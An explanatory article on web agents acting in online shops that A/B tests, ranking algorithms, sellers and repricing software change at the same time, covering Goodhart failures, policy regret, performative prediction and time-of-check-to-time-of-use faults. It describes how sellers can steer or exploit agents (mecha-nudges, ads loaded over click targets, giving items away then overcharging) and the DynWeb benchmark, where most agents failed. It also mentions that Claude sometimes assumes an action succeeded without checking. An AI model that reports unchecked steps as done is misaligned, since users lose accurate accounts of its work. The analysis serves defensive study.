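# AI agents in environments that other optimizers are changing at the same time

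## Agents that share an environment with other optimizers

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser on a user's behalf, such as finding a figure on a statistics portal, filling in a form or buying something. Other processes are usually changing the same websites while it works. Shops test new page designs on their visitors, ranking algorithms reorder products as sales come in, sellers rewrite their listings, and pricing software adjusts prices in response to competitors' prices. Each process optimizes its own measure, such as sales or clicks. Researchers in reinforcement learning, economics, computer security and AI safety have studied parts of the resulting problem, often under different names.

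Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a kettle for under 40 dollars, and the agent goes to an online shop. The shop is running an A/B test, which shows visitors different versions of a page at random and compares the results. The shop also ranks products with a learning algorithm and hosts independent sellers who revise their listings.

### The agent loop

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document nearly the same procedure for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, a developer's program, called a harness, sends the model a task. The model returns a list of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. The harness runs them in order, then captures the new screen and sends it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions. Google's *Computer use* documentation describes the same cycle.

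*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that took second place in a 2026 contest on live websites. At each step, the agent's model receives the task, the permitted actions, the text of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five most recent screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note on what the last action did. It replies with a thought and a single action, such as a click at certain pixel coordinates. The model therefore can't see what happens on the site between screenshots or what other visitors are seeing.

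Some agents take several actions before observing their environment again. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes batches in which the model requests a click, some typing and a screenshot together, and sees the page only after the batch ends. Anthropic also warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after every step.

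To buy the kettle, the agent opens the shop, searches, reads the prices, opens a product page, adds the kettle to the basket and pays. At each step, it acts on the last page it saw.

### What counts as an optimizer

An optimizer is any process that repeatedly adjusts something to raise a score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that internally searches through possible options for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. Under this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle, because the person who designed it did the optimizing. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its behaviour, as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points,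 even when something disturbs it on the way.

The behavioural reading suits the kettle shop better. An A/B testing system that compares two designs does little searching of its own, since people wrote both designs, but the designers and the test together keep moving the page towards whatever sells. The bottle cap is still a useful warning, because a page design that won a test last year and has not changed since is also a product of optimization rather than an optimizer. An agent can therefore encounter the results of optimization even on a page that isn't changing.

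### What moves in the kettle shop, and how fast

An A/B test adjusts the page and measures conversion, the share of visitors who buy. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) collects 318 past website tests, 94 of them from retail. Companies changed elements such as messages, product presentation, price comparisons, forms and the checkout, and the new version won in 137 of the 318 tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that tests typically last between three days and three months. It also reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year. A platform running 10,000 two-week tests a year would have nearly 400 live at any moment, though a given visitor would enter only some of them.

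The ranking algorithm learns from records of what shoppers clicked, put in the basket and bought, and adjusts the order in which kettles appear. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes a production system whose training data has about 60 million rows, organized by search query, product and week. In experiments at eBay, *Progressive Refinement of E-commerce Search Ranking* (2025) used two weeks of search logs to train rankers to score items that sold above items that nobody engaged with. Those rankers also used the buyer's latest clicks. The order that one shopper sees can therefore change within minutes, while the underlying model can change over weeks.

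Sellers adjust titles, images, bullet points and descriptions. Amazon's *Manage Your Experiments*, a tool for brand owners, randomly splits customers between two versions of a listing and reports units sold and conversion. Amazon recommends running each test for 8 to 10 weeks, though results are sometimes available after four, and the tool publishes the winner by default. Prices can change much sooner. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists a competitor's new price, a stock limit and a surge in traffic as common triggers. Software detects competitors' new prices by scraping their sites. A kettle listed at 38 dollars in the search results may cost 41 by the time an agent reaches the checkout.

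### Still, drifting, randomized and responding environments

In a static environment, the next page depends only on the current page and the agent's action. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) writes this as $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the site at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a deterministic function. This assumption is convenient for a benchmark because two agents that take the same actions see the same pages.

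Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) observed in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that most work on language-model agents assumes a world that changes only when the agent acts. They built three games that advance at a fixed rate, even while the model is reasoning. When they cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens of reasoning to 4,000, the score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one game of Snake, the agent hit a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. These are games, with far tighter deadlines than an agent would face in a shop, but the drop gives some idea of how much a good score can depend on the environment not changing while the agent reasons.

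Drift is change that does not depend on what the agent does. For example, a kettle sells out, or a shop redesigns its menus for the holidays. Han encountered drift during evaluation. Some of the contest's 100 public reference answers no longer matched the live sites, so an agent could read the page correctly and still be marked wrong.

If the A/B test randomly sends half of all visitors to version B, two identical runs of the same agent can get different pages even if nothing changes over time. One success and one failure are therefore weak evidence about the agent. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues, classes environments drawn from a fixed distribution as stationary, provided that the agent cannot influence the draw. The agent can influence it if the shop uses a bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards the better-scoring version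 while the experiment is still running, because the agent's own purchase then affects what later visitors see.

A response is a change that another optimizer makes because it has learned from the agent's behaviour. For example, if agents tend to buy the first suitable kettle in a list, the ranking algorithm records the sales and keeps that kettle first. The survey calls drift "passive" non-stationarity and response "active" non-stationarity. It finds that the clear majority of experiments in its field use the passive kind, although a hybrid of the two seems the most representative of many real applications.

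The survey also explains why other parties do not always make an environment unstable. As long as every seller follows a fixed policy, the agent can average over what the sellers do and treat them as part of the scenery:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The left side is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sum runs over the sellers' possible actions $b$, each weighted by its probability under their policy $\pi$. If the sellers revise $\pi$, this probability changes too, and the agent's past experience no longer matches how the shop works.

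Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put drift and response into one formula. At time $t$, a model $\theta$ meets data from the mixture

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that the world produces in response to the model, $P_t$ is the data that outside forces produce, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from outside forces. With $\alpha_t = 0.9$, a tenth of the data is a response to the model's own deployment. Lee and Zrnic find that outside change can make the best choice harder to track, while feedback can make it harder to compute. Their results concern predictive models, which are simpler than agents that act over many steps.

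How strongly other optimizers respond to an agent's behavior depends a good deal on scale. An agent that buys a kettle for one user barely affects the data they learn from. If a single model ran millions of shopping agents, its habits would show up in the sales figures that everyone else learns from. Learning theorists use a measure called policy regret for this situation, which accounts for how the environment would have responded if the agent had followed a different rule.

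### Harm without intent

How much another optimizer's changes hurt the user depends on how its score relates to the user's goal. Suppose the user wants a good kettle for under 40 dollars. The result of a test of two button colours at the checkout has no bearing on that goal. Ranking by sales is partly aligned with it, since people tend to buy kettles that suit them, so sales carry some information about quality. But a ranking that counts revenue will favour a 39-dollar kettle over an equally good one at 25 dollars.

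A seller's interests can directly oppose those of an AI agent's user. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, imagine a shopkeeper who wants customers with larger budgets to choose higher-margin products, and who redesigns her page so that AI agents will make the choices she prefers. That redesign works against a user who mentioned a ceiling of 40 dollars but would have been happy to spend 25. The shopkeeper's and user's interests align when her product is the best one on offer.

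An optimizer can cause harm without opposing the agent. Suppose version B of the shop's page moves the delivery charge from the product page to the last step of the checkout. More visitors complete their purchase, so the testing system adopts version B. The agent sees a price of 38 dollars on the product page but pays 44 once delivery is added. Nobody designed version B to mislead agents, and perhaps nobody at the shop knew that agents were visiting. A defence that scans pages for malicious instructions would not catch this, because the page contains none.

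Frey and Ethayarajh build this possibility into their definition of a mecha-nudge, a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it applies whether the seller optimized the text deliberately, copied a successful competitor or changed something for an unrelated reason. They argue that environments become optimized in all these ways for the agents that make decisions in them. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, also defines failure by its outcome. In his definition, an agent that could do well in some circumstances ends up harming its own outcome because of what other agents do, with or without malice.

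### Goodhart's law and failures that need more than one optimizer

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score is a proxy for a goal, and optimizing the score strongly tends to find cases where the two differ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the score further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how likely very large gaps between the score and the goal are.

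In one example of the strong form, Facebook weakened the quality terms in its ranking, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items after a month, but were less active overall after two years. Sigerson and colleagues, who recount the case, add that such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring for Netflix but less so for the kettle buyer, because neither the short-run score nor the long-run one includes the buyer's goal.

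*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, repeats a standard list of four mechanisms behind the law. In the regressional kind, score and goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, pressure pushes the system out of the range where the correlation held. The causal kind arises when an intervention breaks the link that produced the correlation, and the adversarial kind when another party exploits the score. Manheim starts from these and names five failures that can arise once several agents are optimizing:

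1. Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so set off one of the single-agent failures. Fishing fleets in separate regions each watch their own catch while the total crosses the point at which the fish population collapses.
2. Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists whose projects would all benefit one another spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
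3. Adversarial optimization, which Manheim's abstract calls adversarial misalignment: an opponent uses its model of a victim to select cases that the victim handles badly. A chess engine learns which openings its opponent plays worst and chooses those.
4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. A seller posts fake reviews, or discourages unhappy customers from writing real ones.
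5. Goal co-option: an opponent controls a system on which the victim runs or relies, and changes its objective, inputs or outputs. An attacker flips some of the labels in a classifier's training data.

The first two failure modes can occur without an opponent. In Manheim's toy model of accidental steering, each agent $i$ raises its own variable $x_i$. Everyone's outcome is $a + \sum x_i$ while the sum is at or below a threshold $T$, and $a - \sum x_i$ above it. No agent can see the others' variables, so raising its own looks like an improvement until the outcome collapses. Shopping agents could cause a similar collapse if they all ordered from the same well-reviewed kettle seller, each for good reasons, until the seller could no longer deliver.

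In his model of adversarial optimization, the victim wants high quality but sees only a noisy measurement of it, and the opponent steers the victim towards cases where the noise is large. A seller could do this by listing one mediocre kettle twenty times. With three or four reviews per listing, a few listings will average five stars by luck, and an agent that sorts by rating will pick one of those. Unlike in spoofing, every review is genuine.

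Manheim supports the list with toy models and scattered cases, and he judged that the failures seen by then had caused minimal disruption. He mainly discusses pairs of agents, or groups of agents that are harmless individually. He also excludes systems that help produce the data that confirms them, such as a crime prediction system that sends more police to a district and then learns from the extra crime they record. This excludes the shop's ranking algorithm, which puts a kettle at the top of the page and then counts its sales.

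## What changes when the environment learns from the agent

A ranking algorithm that learns from sales it helped cause is in a feedback loop, and so is an agent whose purchases it learns from. The usual guarantees for learning algorithms don't account for such loops. They compare what the algorithm earned with what it could have earned from the same sequence of events, such as the same list of prices. An agent whose own choices shaped those events can meet this standard and still do badly.

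### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Suppose an item is worth 10 to a buyer on each of 100 days. The seller starts at a price of 5, raises the price by 1 after each sale and lowers it by 1 after each refusal. A buyer who accepts any price up to 10 pays 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 over the first six days, gaining 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. From then on the price alternates between 11, which the buyer refuses, and 10, which leaves no gain. The buyer's total gain over the 100 days is 15.

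Another buyer refuses to pay more than 5. The price alternates daily between 5 and 6, starting at 5. This buyer makes 50 purchases that each gain 5, for a total of 250.

Ordinary regret measures how much more the best fixed rule would have gained on the same list of prices the buyer saw. The first buyer accepted every price below 10 and gained 15, the most any rule could have gained on that list, so its regret is zero. The second buyer saw prices that alternated between 5 and 6. Accepting both would have gained 450 on that list, so its regret is 200, even though it gained 235 more than the first buyer.

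Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this measure loses much of its meaning once the other side reacts. They write $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for the loss in round $t$, which may depend on every action so far. If $X_t$ is what the learner did and $y$ is a fixed alternative, ordinary regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y)\right]$$

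The second term changes only the current action and keeps the learner's real history. It describes a buyer who secretly refuses at 6 while the seller reacts as though the sale had gone through. Policy regret changes the history as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

The first buyer's policy regret is 235 compared with refusing any price above 5. A stricter limit does even better if the seller will drop the price that far. For example, a buyer who refuses to pay more than 1 waits four days, then buys every other day at 1 and gains 432 in total. The two formulas give the same number when the environment doesn't react to the agent's actions.

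A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look worse. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which every option incurs the maximum loss, then repeats that action. Its regret stops growing because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

### What a learner can achieve against a reacting opponent

An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Many algorithms achieve this for ordinary regret, whatever the opponent does, but Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve it for policy regret against every opponent.

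Their proof uses an opponent that can permanently punish the learner for its first action. The opponent picks an action that the learner has some probability $p$ of choosing first. The learner loses nothing in the first round. If it chose that action, it loses 1 in every later round regardless of what it does. Otherwise, it loses nothing in later rounds either. Its expected total loss is about $pT$, while repeating any other action from the start would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round. A website that permanently blocked an account over its first request would behave much like this.

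The same paper shows that learning becomes possible if the opponent's memory is limited, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the $m$ before it. The method is to act more slowly. The learner divides time into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and passes only the block's average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent is reacting to that action alone. If the underlying algorithm has regret $R(J)$ after $J$ decisions, then for blocks longer than $m$

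$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer blocks shrink the middle term, which covers the rounds still affected by earlier actions. They also leave fewer decisions to learn from, which raises the first term. For a learner that chooses among a few options and sees only the result of its own choice, $R(J)$ grows like $\sqrt{J}$. Blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds then balance the two terms, and policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 if regret grew like $\sqrt{T}$.

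Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. Later work answered this for the simplest environment with memory, which adds a penalty whenever the learner changes its action. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved that the $T^{2/3}$ rate is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) found the exact rate, which is $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$ for a fixed number of options. Gan's algorithm improves on plain blocks by switching at random moments within them and giving more weight to what it observes near a switch. The improvement is only logarithmic, so even this mild form of memory makes learning much slower.

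The seller in the 100-day example doesn't strictly meet the condition, because the price is a running total of all past sales and refusals. But a buyer can always bring the price back down by refusing for a few days. Arora and colleagues mention earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter showing that environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes are learnable in the long run.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, 2026) consider bounded memory too strict an assumption for games, because one early move can change what the opponents see, and so what they do, well over $m$ rounds later. They prove that a learner can achieve low policy regret in general only if its opponents and the strategies it compares itself with have imperfect recall, and those strategies also change slowly. Limiting each player's memory to the last round isn't enough,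 because a player can encode older events in its latest action. Their positive results therefore assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially.

Their main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players have no ordinary regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, which gives each of them 0.2 per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, each gets 0.6. Yet tit-for-tat has large ordinary regret, because that measure holds the opponent's later moves fixed, so defecting against a cooperating opponent always looks better. Tit-for-tat has low regret under the measure Liu and colleagues propose. Similarly, the buyer who refuses at 6 gives up an immediate gain for the sake of later prices.

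### Models that change the data they learn from

A parallel theory deals with predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A bank's model may rate an applicant as risky, for example, and the high interest rate that follows makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. A model's performative risk is its average loss $\ell$ on the data that it brings about:

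$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it itself produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining it on the data collected while it was in use gives back the same model. Suppose a shop predicts weekly sales of a kettle and gives products with high predictions a better place on the page. If the prediction is $\theta$, average sales are $10 + e\theta$, where $e$ measures how strongly the prediction affects sales. The prediction that minimizes squared error on last week's data is that week's average sales, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $10 + e\theta$.

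With $e = 0.5$, retraining from 0 gives 10, 15 and 17.5, then approaches 20, with the remaining distance halving each time. With $e = 1.2$, the values are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Let $\varepsilon$ bound how far the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. Let $\gamma$ be a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and let $\beta$ limit how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

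$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In the kettle example $\gamma = \beta$, so the condition is $e < 1$. For each assumption, the paper gives a counterexample in which that assumption fails and retraining never settles.

In the kettle example, the stable prediction is also optimal, because predictions shift average sales without changing how much sales vary. A coin example in the same paper separates the two. A feature $X$ is either $1$ or $-1$, the model predicts that an event will happen with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The stable and optimal parameters are

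$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$, the stable model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83% and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model's probability estimate is less accurate, but its average loss is lower because the higher prediction moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome more predictable. Retraining never finds this model because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change the data. Perdomo and colleagues show that all stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly curved and the data respond weakly to the model.

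The buyer's rule of accepting any price up to 10 resembles a stable model that is far from optimal. The prices it produces give the buyer no reason to change it.

Some environments have no stable model. In another example from the paper, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Road traffic can behave like this when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers away and a forecast of light traffic attracts them. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the learner pick at random among several models. They prove that if an algorithm with no ordinary regret produces a sequence of models, choosing uniformly among them is approximately stable, however the data change in response. In the example, the learner could pick at random between predictions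 just below and just above one half, and no single prediction would do much better on the resulting mix of data.

This strong stability result has a clear practical use in stopping runaway retraining, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Farina and Perdomo define stability by comparing models on data that the deployed mixture has already shaped, much as ordinary regret compares buyers on prices that have already been set.

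### Several learners at once

Suppose two shops' models predict sales of the same kettle, and average sales are $10 + 0.6\theta_1 + 0.6\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two predictions. If the second prediction stays at 0 and the first model is retrained repeatedly, its prediction converges to 25. If both predictions start at 0 and the models are retrained together, each prediction goes to 10, 22, then 36.4, and diverges, as the single model's did with $e = 1.2$. A developer who tested either model while the other's prediction stayed fixed would have found it safe to retrain.

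Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to several learners whose models jointly affect the data they learn from. In one example, several navigation apps forecast travel times, drivers use the forecasts to choose routes, and those choices determine the travel times that every app then learns from. The paper gives conditions under which joint retraining converges to an equilibrium where each model is the best for the data that all of them produce. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner also accounts for its own effect on the data. Narang and colleagues consider this outcome more informative, but they can find it efficiently only in a restricted class of games. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that when several learners predict the same outcome, updating too aggressively can make a stable system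 unstable and even chaotic.

Learners with opposed goals may never settle on fixed strategies, however well each learns. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a broad family of no-regret algorithms in games of this type and proved that the players' strategies keep returning close to where they started.

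Let $x$ be the matcher's probability of heads and $y$ the other player's. Under one common rule from this family, multiplicative weights in continuous time, the probabilities change as follows:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot{y} = -\,y(1-y)(4x-2)$$

Suppose $x$ starts at 0.8 and $y$ at 0.5. The matcher plays heads too often, so the other player moves towards tails. The matcher then moves towards tails too, which makes heads the better choice for the other player, and the cycle repeats. The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant at 0.04, but it would be 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. Each probability keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8, although both average 0.5 over time.

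As Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, an observer can't tell from low regret whether a system like this has converged or is cycling. The average strategy is also of little use to an agent that visits once, since the agent faces whatever strategy is in play at that moment. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that when payoffs vary in a repeating pattern, average strategies need not converge to the equilibrium, even if the equilibrium never moves.

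### How a strategic party can exploit a no-regret learner

A party that knows how an agent learns can use that knowledge to plan its own actions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a buyer that runs a "mean-based" algorithm, which rarely picks an option whose total reward so far is well below that of the best option. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

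In their example, the buyer's value for an item changes from round to round. It is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time, and the buyer learns separately for each value. Any of those three values, used as a fixed price, earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. No fixed price does better. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1:

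- When the value is 1, the buyer always takes the item, since the price never exceeds its value.
- When the value is 1/2, the buyer has built up a gain of 1/2 per round in which this value came up. It then loses 1/2 each time at the new price, and the total only reaches zero at the very end, so it keeps buying.
- When the value is 1/4, the earlier gain lasts until about round 800, and then the buyer stops.

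The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, and another 200 from the half of the remaining rounds in which the value is at least 1/2. This total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would earn. With a more elaborate set of options, the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's value, which is 600 in this example. The buyer still has no regret, because never buying would have been no better.

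Braverman and colleagues note that a buyer who doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether the high price is permanent or an anomaly, so the buyer can't be sure it should stop. A rule against bidding above the item's value helps, but another of their schemes still earns the seller 350 from a buyer who follows this rule, less than 400 but more than 300. They also construct a learning algorithm that removes the seller's advantage entirely. It compares its results with those it would have got by playing as if its value were lower, so the buyer with value 1/2 learns from the buyer with value 1/4, who stopped at round 800.

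*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) generalizes this from auctions to any two-player game. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Under mild assumptions, a strategic player can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner, the strategic player can sometimes get more. The table gives one such game, where each cell lists the strategic player's payoff first and the learner's second, and $\delta$ is a small positive number.

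| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. Suppose the strategic player chooses Top for the first half of the game. The learner settles on Left, which earns slightly more than Right, while Middle builds up a large deficit. The strategic player then switches to Bottom. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its deficit takes the whole second half to disappear. Left soon loses its lead, so the learner moves to Right and stays there almost to the end. The strategic player earns 2 per round in the second half and about 1 per round overall.

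Deng and colleagues identify three situations in which the strategic player can't beat the Stackelberg value: the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, the learner has only two actions, or the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. In the game above, the learner would have gained by playing Middle whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is large. Shopping rarely meets either of the first two conditions, since both sides can gain from a sale and there are many products.

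Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan against a mean-based learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that this problem is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. That offers an agent little protection, because a seller can profit without the best plan by giving something away and then overcharging, which requires hardly any computation.

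### Where web agents depart from the theory

These theorems assume a learner that faces the same choice many times and updates after each round. A shopping agent may buy one kettle for one user and never return. If it pays 6 for an item worth 10, it has served that user well, and any later price increase affects other people. The 100-day example could therefore describe 100 users, each with their own copy of the agent. No single copy would gain from refusing a price of 6, but a rule of always refusing prices above 5 gains far more in total, even though half the users go without the item. Policy regret then matters more to the developer, who chooses the rule for all copies, than to any one agent.

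A developer could in principle learn in blocks, keeping one version of the agent in place until the environment has adjusted to it. Each block would have to be at least as long as the period of past behaviour that affects the environment, which the developer usually doesn't know. The experimental eBay rankers described earlier learned from two weeks of search logs. If a shop's ranking depended on exactly two weeks of behaviour, a year would allow at most 26 blocks, and fewer if each were long enough to observe the settled response. Other optimizers would also be changing the shop in the meantime, which breaks the original performative prediction theory's assumption that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use.

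Language models may lack even ordinary no-regret guarantees. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reports cases in which the regret of pre-trained models grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and proposes a training loss that penalizes regret directly. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) summarizes later evaluations in which language models explored poorly without outside help and performed worse when the environment changed over time. The paper also extends regret training to target low swap regret, the property that limits exploitation in Deng and colleagues' analysis. Its theory covers only a single layer of attention, so it is a first step towards protecting a full-sized agent.

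Agents could also reason about the other side. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that language models can reach equilibrium play in endlessly repeated games if they infer their opponents' strategies and weigh the future consequences of each move. Agents that consider only the current round generally can't sustain such play when it depends on future rewards. The buyer who accepts a price of 6 because the item is worth 10 is considering only the current round. To do better, an agent would need to know that the seller reacts to sales, and it has little chance of learning this from a single visit to a product page.

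## Pages and shared files that change before the agent acts

During a single visit, a page can change between the agent's screenshot and its click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The check-to-use gap, the time from a screenshot to the action based on it, averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The model spent most of that time reasoning.

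The odds of a change during the gap depend on how often the page changes. If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the probability of at least one during a gap of $\Delta$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta}$$

A price that changes every five minutes on average has about a 2% chance of changing within 6.5 seconds and about a 6% chance within 19 seconds. A stock quote that updates every few seconds will usually change during gaps this long, while a redesign that happens every few months will almost never fall within one.

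### How the same click comes to mean something else

Computer security researchers call this fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps in a different file under the same name before the program opens it. Operating systems can prevent this by tying the program to the file itself instead of its name, or by combining the check and the use in one operation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents* that browsers offer no such combined operation to an outside agent.

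They define the fault for a single action $a$. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent checks it and $s_u$ the state when the action arrives. $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that the action refers to in state $s$. The agent is vulnerable when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

The first condition alone is harmless. For example, a clock in the corner of the page can tick without affecting what a click on the Buy button does.

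Jiang and colleagues describe three kinds of change that can meet both conditions. The first is a change of layout. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an agent may choose where to click to continue reading, but before it clicks, the site loads an advertisement over part of that area. The click can then land on the advertisement and take the browser to the advertiser's page.

Data can also change while the layout stays the same. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs 600 dollars or less. The page shows 500 dollars, but the price rises to 700 while the model is still reasoning. The Buy button hasn't moved, so the agent's click orders a ticket that is 100 dollars over the limit. In Jiang and colleagues' version of this case, the next page doesn't show the new price either, so the agent can't notice the increase there.

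Finally, something the agent needs for its next step can expire. For example, a one-time login code may stop working before the agent submits it. The site then issues another code, and an agent that always takes longer than a code lasts can keep retrying forever.

### The DynWeb test

Jiang and colleagues built the DynWeb benchmark to test for all three. It has nine synthetic cases, in which pages change on a fixed schedule, and five cases on real sites. The real-site cases include rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices for Apple shares and Bitcoin, and a Google Sheets cell that other people are editing.

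Seven of the ten open-source agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) passed all five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

These results show that the agents had no protection, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would be harmed, because the synthetic pages change at moments chosen to expose the fault. Some of the real cases are also strict, such as one where an agent fails if the Bitcoin price it reports has moved since it looked. The same thing could happen to a person reading the price aloud.

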